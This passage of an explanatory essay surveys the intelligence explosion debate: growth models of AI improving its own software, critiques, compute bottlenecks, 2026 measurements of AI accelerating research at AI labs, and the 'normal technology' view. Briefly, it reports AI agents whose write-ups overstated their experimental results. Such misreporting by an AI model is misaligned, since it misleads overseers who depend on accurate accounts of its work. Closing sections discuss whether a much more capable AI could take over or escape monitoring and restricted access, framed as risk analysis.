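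With $\lambda - \beta = 0.2$, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, because $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$. Infinitely many doublings then take about 93 months in total, so on paper the software becomes infinitely good in less than eight years. With $\lambda - \beta = -0.2$, the software never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After two years, the software is about 4.5 times as good as at the start in the accelerating case and 3.7 times as good in the slowing one, and noisy data could easily hide that difference.

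Software cannot become infinitely good, because any calculation needs some minimum number of steps. Eventually there are no more doublings to find. As the software nears its limits, $\beta$ rises until it overtakes $\lambda$ and progress slows down. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He thinks the equation could still describe much of the improvement well, as an exponential curve can describe a growing population until it gets crowded.

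Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, guess that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching these limits. A trillion is about 40 doublings, which the accelerating series completes only 11 days before the 93 months are up. But the last of those doublings would take less than two days, while companies currently need about three months to train a leading model. Ord calls the time each trip around the loop takes the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. In the example, the eleventh doubling takes just three months. After that, developers would have to train models faster or get more than one doubling out of each generation to stay on schedule.

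Holding computing power fixed makes this a test of software alone. The number of chips a company owns affects only $k$. With twice as many chips, it could run twice as many AI researchers and progress faster at every stage, but whether its progress accelerates would still depend on $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The equation leaves out experiments, though. Better software gives the company more AI researchers but no more chips to test their ideas on.

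The model also describes the same kind of worker becoming cheaper to run, rather than more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If research needs all of those tasks, a vast supply of AI labour for some of them does little to get the rest done.

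### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky (2013) had already made returns the central issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how much extra thinking an AI would get back if it invested its thinking in getting more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, $m$, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1.

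In Fermi's reactor, $m$ was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons that came out immediately had brought $m$ to 1.0006 alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood the atoms, and he couldn't have learned it by extending the curve on his instruments. Yudkowsky wanted people to look for the causes behind growth curves, and wasn't arguing that AI would behave like uranium. He thought people understood intelligence much less well than Fermi understood neutrons.

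The threshold in this example differs slightly from the one in the growth model. In a reactor with a steady $m$ above 1, the reaction doubles at regular intervals, which corresponds to $\lambda = \beta$. The reactor becomes a bomb if those intervals are short enough, even if they never get shorter. So an AI feedback loop could be frighteningly fast without accelerating, which is another reason Ord's generation time matters.

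Yudkowsky described three cases:

- **Fizzle.** Each extra unit of performance takes exponentially more computing power. A company builds an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and a million copies achieve only slightly more than one.
- **Combustion.** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. No single AI matters much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
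- **Explosion.** An AI reinvests its gains quickly in its own software and hardware, and pulls far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than a slowdown. He argued that our ancestors' brains improved greatly without needing exponentially more evolution for each step, and that human civilisation has grown even though people could never reinvest the proceeds in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. This is a reason to doubt that returns to intelligence are always tiny, but it doesn't show how hard engineers would find the next improvement, because evolution doesn't work the way engineers do. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled the question. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns precisely enough that historical evidence could refute some of them.

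### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the strong claim that the general intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim's defenders never justified their assumptions about growth.

Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that a spell of fast growth isn't enough. In a model that Bostrom used, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted an infinite population by 2026, but then growth slowed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses the same history as an example of acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years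 to double from its level in the year 0, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Both are right about population. Growth can accelerate through several doublings in a row, which makes an intelligence explosion less extraordinary than it sounds, but those five doublings multiplied the population by only 32, far less than the thousandfold growth in Bostrom's model.

Thorstad's second objection is that ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He adds that using AI researchers wouldn't help, because the problem gets harder whoever works on it.

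People who use the growth model accept all this and measure it with $\beta$. For them, the outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The figures for Moore's law are less discouraging than they look. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings of output, while an eighteenfold increase in effort is just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of output. Davidson and colleagues report nearly the same ratio for computing power per dollar. The effort in these figures includes money and equipment as well as thinking, so adding AI researchers alone would achieve less. Still, chips kept improving quickly even as they became harder to improve, whereas drugs did not.

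Thorstad's third objection, bottlenecks, is stronger. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. A defender could fairly reply that a tenfold speedup would be plenty to worry about, but it is far less than Bostrom described.

The fourth objection is that growth runs into physical constraints. Chips already have parts only about ten times as wide as an atom, they overheat, and new factories cost billions. These are mainly limits on hardware, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that AI might improve dramatically through software alone, on existing chips.

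Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

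The ratings are a weak example, because the scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The research organisation METR now produces the kind of measure Thorstad asked for, an estimate of how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled human. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. A critic can still question whether a system that completes tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent, but the feedback loop depends only on how much better the system is at AI research.

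### Arguments that assume their conclusion

Thorstad also examines philosophers' arguments for an explosion. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. His evidence was that Turing, with only somewhat more design ability than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Turing also had many contemporaries who were more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer.

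Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low resistance to improvement. Thorstad says that two of them merely restate the hope they are meant to support. One was that a single clever insight about software might produce superintelligence, and the other was that an AI might become good enough at general reasoning to apply it to itself and improve rapidly. Both describe an intelligence explosion without giving any evidence that one would happen.

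The charge seems right. Bostrom did offer one argument with numbers, but he supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. This amounts to setting $\beta$ at zero, so that further doublings never get harder to find. The eighteenfold rise in effort shows that they do get harder. Economists have since replaced these arguments with estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which can be tested against evidence.

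### Three loops instead of one

"Self-improvement" can mean improving several things. Davidson and colleagues divide intelligence explosions into three types by how much of the work AI has to take over. Their figures are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Type | What AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
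|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on AI software | Months to train a new model | about 50% | $10^{12}$ |
| AI-technology | That, and research on chips | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 75% | $10^{18}$ |
| Full-stack | All that, and making the chips, from mining to building factories | Years to build factories | about 90% | $10^{23}$ |

The last column gives the increase in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. The full-stack loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots can build more robots. If twice as many robots can build twice as many, returns match effort, and any improvement in the robots' design makes returns exceed effort.

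So a critic who shows that progress from software alone would stall hasn't ruled out an intelligence explosion. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves rapidly but progress peters out after about a thousandfold gain. The chip and factory loops then start slowly and eventually become extremely fast. They think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely.

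This division matters for the classic argument about AI risk, which is strongest if one project gains a large lead before anyone can react. Only a software explosion would be likely to happen that fast with so few people involved, but it also has the lowest odds of the types. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, factories and many governments, and people would have years to notice it.

### How large are the returns?

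The usual summary figure is $r = \lambda/\beta$, which economists call the returns to research effort. If doubling research effort eventually makes software four times as efficient, $r$ is 2. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Most estimates of $r$ are close enough to 1 to leave the question open. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs thinking 30 times as fast. Its central estimate of $r$ is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and got central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Two of their three 90% intervals include values below 1.

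Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged those estimates to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which would mean each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

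A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because economists generally expect researchers to get in each other's way. One possible explanation is that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from chips, since computing power was growing rapidly over the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The exact values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ matter as well as their ratio. If both were half as large, $r$ would be unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

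Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, while people still do much of the work. They calculate that it would reach that point if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, though they think this figure is rising. The estimate relies on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's own engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Their result doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, who asked what would happen after full automation.

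Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing almost no computing power, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. They call this a growth spurt and think spurts are likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

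### Would the chips run out first?

The biggest dispute is over how much the need to run experiments would slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold but the number of chips didn't, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

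Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well extra thinking can substitute for computing power. The answer depended on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In their baseline model, where they don't, thinking substitutes well for computing power, so a company with enough AI researchers could manage without more chips. In their other model, where experiments do have to grow, extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra chips. More efficient algorithms wouldn't necessarily help, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but also make the largest models more powerful, which raises the scale that experiments have to match.

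Ho and Whitfill considered a case in between. If about two thirds of the value of research inputs comes from computing power, then increasing the thinking without the computing power gives only a third of the benefit. That divides their own estimates of $r$ by three, which puts all of them below 1. Chan and colleagues based their 17-month calculation on the same estimates without dividing them. They said that it assumed no other bottlenecks, but the five-week figure depends heavily on that assumption.

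There are good arguments on the other side. Researchers can sometimes predict from very small tests how an idea will work at large scale, and AI might get better at this. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask readers to imagine an AI company with the usual amount of computing power but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more and much faster researchers to make much more. The comparison shows that researchers' numbers and speed matter today, but it doesn't quite show that increasing them would keep helping. Computing power might become the limit, just as a restaurant with one oven would serve fewer meals if it lost half its cooks but might serve no more if it hired a hundred.

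Past progress doesn't settle the dispute either. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, an AI with a fixed supply of chips would soon exhaust the improvements it could use. But researchers may have found such algorithms because their companies were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for other kinds. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover. The results would be better evidence than any of these arguments.

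### A speed-up without a runaway loop

Progress could also become much faster as soon as AI takes over the research, whatever happens afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt argued in a 2026 Alignment Forum post that full automation would probably bring a large speed-up even if the feedback loop was too weak for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson credits Greenblatt with this point in *Speed-up calculator* and quantifies it.

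Part of the speed-up comes from having a workforce that runs on chips, which companies can add faster than they can hire people. The rest comes from the loop, which amplifies progress even when $r$ is below 1. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and new chips improve software by 1%. The better software does enough extra research to add another 0.5%, which adds another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, the loop multiplies progress by $1/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.9$ the factor is 10, and as $r$ approaches 1 it grows without limit.

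Using quick guesses, Davidson estimated that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast and AI progress as a whole 2.1 times as fast. Both estimates depend on computing power continuing to grow exponentially. If companies stopped adding chips, most of this speed-up would fade.

The initial jump might be larger than that. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. If AI as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's models, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands. Twenty million researchers sharing the same chips wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster, but even a modest fraction of that speedup would be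 dramatic.

A one-time jump in the speed of progress can matter more than whether progress then speeds up or slows down. If automation makes progress ten times as fast at the start of the table's slowing case ($\lambda - \beta = -0.2$), the first doubling takes 1.2 months and the next 1.4. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software is a thousand times better after about two years. The accelerating case, without the jump, takes almost six years to improve that much and doesn't overtake the slowing case until about the seventh year.

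Whether this would count as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for abilities that go to infinity in a finite time, which excludes progress that slows down, however fast it is at first. Chan and colleagues use it for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which a loop with $r$ below 1 could do for a while. Two people could therefore agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

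## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Growth models mostly describe what happens after AI takes over all the research. That hasn't happened yet, but in 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators published figures on how much AI already contributes. Some measure how much code AI writes, others how much research it leads, and a few how fast AI models improve. Only the last kind measures progress, because a company could let AI write all its code and still improve its models no faster than before.

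The figures could fit three situations. Under ordinary automation, AI takes over tasks but progress continues at its old pace, because the work still done by people limits it or because good ideas get harder to find. Under a steady speed-up, progress moves to a faster pace and stays there. In a runaway loop, the pace keeps rising.

| Observation | Ordinary automation | Steady speed-up | Runaway loop |
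|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code AI writes | Rises towards 100% | Rises towards 100% | Rises towards 100% |
| Share of research AI leads | Rises, then stalls where the work still needs people | Rises, and may stall | Rises until people are hardly needed |
| AI invents new methods | Not necessary | Not necessary | Probably necessary in the end |
| Pace of progress (old pace = 1) | Stays near 1 | Goes to, say, 2 and stays there | Goes to 2, then 3, then 5 |

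### Code

The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to collect and the least informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites later figures from a securities filing, in which Claude accounted for over 90% of code contributions in September and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

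The two reports may not count code the same way. Even so, Anthropic's engineers probably did not become five times as productive over one summer. Anthropic had already warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, and that human review of the code had become a bottleneck.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

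Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey in that report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

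### Research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The Chinese news site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had used it to rate more than sixty kinds of AI research task.

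By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. If Claude had been just short of leading a quarter of the tasks in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to lead all of those tasks. A Claude model also did the rating, and people outside the company can't check its ratings against the original records.

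Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the test is better evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgement than researchers.

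In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

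Epoch AI ran a harder test of invention, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Agents had to find a training method that was new to them and performed as well as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so they weren't really inventing anything.

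The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked well enough to publish, and most ideas don't. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. It would be useful to know how many researchers would have done better than 15%.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had researchers judge AI agents' work on the researchers' own unpublished questions. The agents did all the engineering on two questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about two case studies, argues that the usual benchmarks are a limited guide because their tasks are narrow and have easily checked answers. Two cases are very few, but they fit Anthropic's own account that Claude is better at carrying out well-specified experiments than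 at choosing what to work on.

The poor results count mainly against the view that AI could already take over research altogether, and they don't rule out a speed-up. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI can do much of this without brilliant ideas.

### The pace of progress

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

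Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3.

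A faster pace could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers.

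*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that the speedup in Anthropic's models in late 2025 may have come from a training advance that had reached OpenAI earlier. OpenAI's models showed a similar change in 2024, when they began to improve about twice as fast around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI research assistants with that change. Epoch AI had found that three of four measures of AI capability showed acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, so there is a precedent for a speedup without much help from AI.

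This is a serious alternative, and the public data don't rule it out. METR may have seen evidence that does, but readers can't check it. The lower figure for all developers is also consistent with Anthropic partly catching up.

Some readers suspected that progress had instead made a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump but argues that the unreleased ones don't. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump fits quite well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before.

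Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

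If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose software and training compute each used to provide half of all progress. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow any faster, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour, because $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that AI's help is now equivalent to having about ten times the labour, though the figure could be much higher or lower.

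Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's tenfold figure. But METR distrusts self-reports of this kind, and Cotra's calculation rests on the assumption that AI caused most of the speed-up. A critic could argue that because a tenfold gain in labour is hard to believe, AI probably didn't cause most of the speed-up.

Google DeepMind's internal capability index, by contrast, had risen at a steady rate, according to the October report, which attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI's help was only offsetting the growing difficulty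 of finding new ideas. But his remark, made in an interview, is weaker evidence than the index, and people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from coding assistance to a model that builds its successor.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their story, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly.

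Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sharply revised these forecasts. They concern when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than only the best human researchers. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

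They inferred from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then compared several ways of extending the trends.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
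| Extend Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company, and several use the same estimate of that company's speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the last row loses its basis. The straight-line forecast holds up better because it assumes that the faster pace will continue, but not that AI caused it or that progress will accelerate further. Someone could therefore accept the 2027 date and still doubt that a runaway loop will follow.

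### Steady or runaway?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration requires better models to provide more research labour, that labour to produce more useful research, and that research to produce better models. Davidson became much more confident about the first of these links. He became only slightly more confident about the second, because a doubled pace rules out the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks but not the view that they will limit progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. Davidson thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

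The scores since October 2025 can't show whether progress has moved to a faster but constant pace or is accelerating in a runaway loop. They lie roughly along a straight line that is steeper than the old one, which fits a constant pace, but the early part of a runaway loop could look much the same. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be. If it stays at that pace, the next six months will bring a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles every year, they will bring about 1.2 years' worth. The difference is about 3 points on Anthropic's index, and dprkay noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be two versions of the same model. After a full year the difference would be more than 13 points, which would be hard to miss.

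Even then, Anthropic's supply of chips will have been growing, so a rising pace wouldn't show that software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply. The tests may also stop being useful before they can record the difference. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

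## Is the framing ahistorical?

Some critics of the intelligence explosion think the idea leaves out history, so better measurements wouldn't satisfy them. Some say it doesn't account for how slowly powerful technologies have spread. Others say it treats intelligence as a natural quantity, like height, and leaves out how people have used the concept to rank one another. Still others say talk of superintelligence helps the companies building AI by drawing attention away from the harm AI does now. These complaints concern different histories, so someone could accept one and reject the rest.

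### How long did electricity take?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to the intelligence explosion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sums up their account as four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The examples below come mostly from *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk Narayanan gave to machine learning researchers in July 2026.

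| Stage | What happens | Electricity | AI in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Scientists work out electromagnetism | Companies train language models |
| Innovation | Firms turn methods into products | Engineers design electrical appliances | Firms build coding agents |
| Adoption | People choose to use the products | Factory owners swap steam engines for electric generators | Programmers try out the agents |
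| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit | Owners rebuild factories around the assembly line | Perhaps each company makes its own software |

Early factories had one huge steam engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. Replacing it with an electric generator didn't bring the gains owners had hoped for. Those came when owners realised they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the machines around the work. This took 40 years, and it also changed how firms trained and hired people. Narayanan thinks the same stage has barely begun for AI, even in programming.

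There is some evidence for this in how people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, and Vinsel (2026) calls this adoption boring in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*.

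Narayanan's team has also studied one reason firms might hesitate, which is that AI agents can be unreliable. Suppose two agents each get 70% of tasks right. A firm can hand tasks over to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70%, but if the other agent might fail at any task three times in ten, someone has to check all its work. Standard tests give both agents the same score. The team found that over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

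### Does power follow from intelligence?

Slow diffusion would only delay an AI takeover, but Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that intelligence wouldn't give a machine control of the world. They say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have gained it mainly through tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI is one of those tools. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI and people who also have AI, since better AI makes both more capable.

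Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many limits on an AI's power come from outside it. A new medicine often needs 10 to 15 years of trials on thousands of patients, and an AI can't shorten those trials by rewriting its own code. They don't expect people to let AI systems act without restrictions, either. Owners can audit the systems, monitor them and restrict their access, and they expect this kind of work to make up more and more of people's jobs.

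The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had a party, a police force and an army, which skill at planning doesn't automatically supply. This is a fair objection to definitions like the one Everitt and colleagues use. But the example isn't entirely reassuring, because Stalin started without those things and got them by working inside institutions that other people had built.

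The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It accepts that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but worries about what comes later. A good password stops an ordinary thief but not a national intelligence agency, so agencies that face one another care a great deal about their own staff's loyalty. By analogy, people facing a much more capable AI would need it to be on their side.

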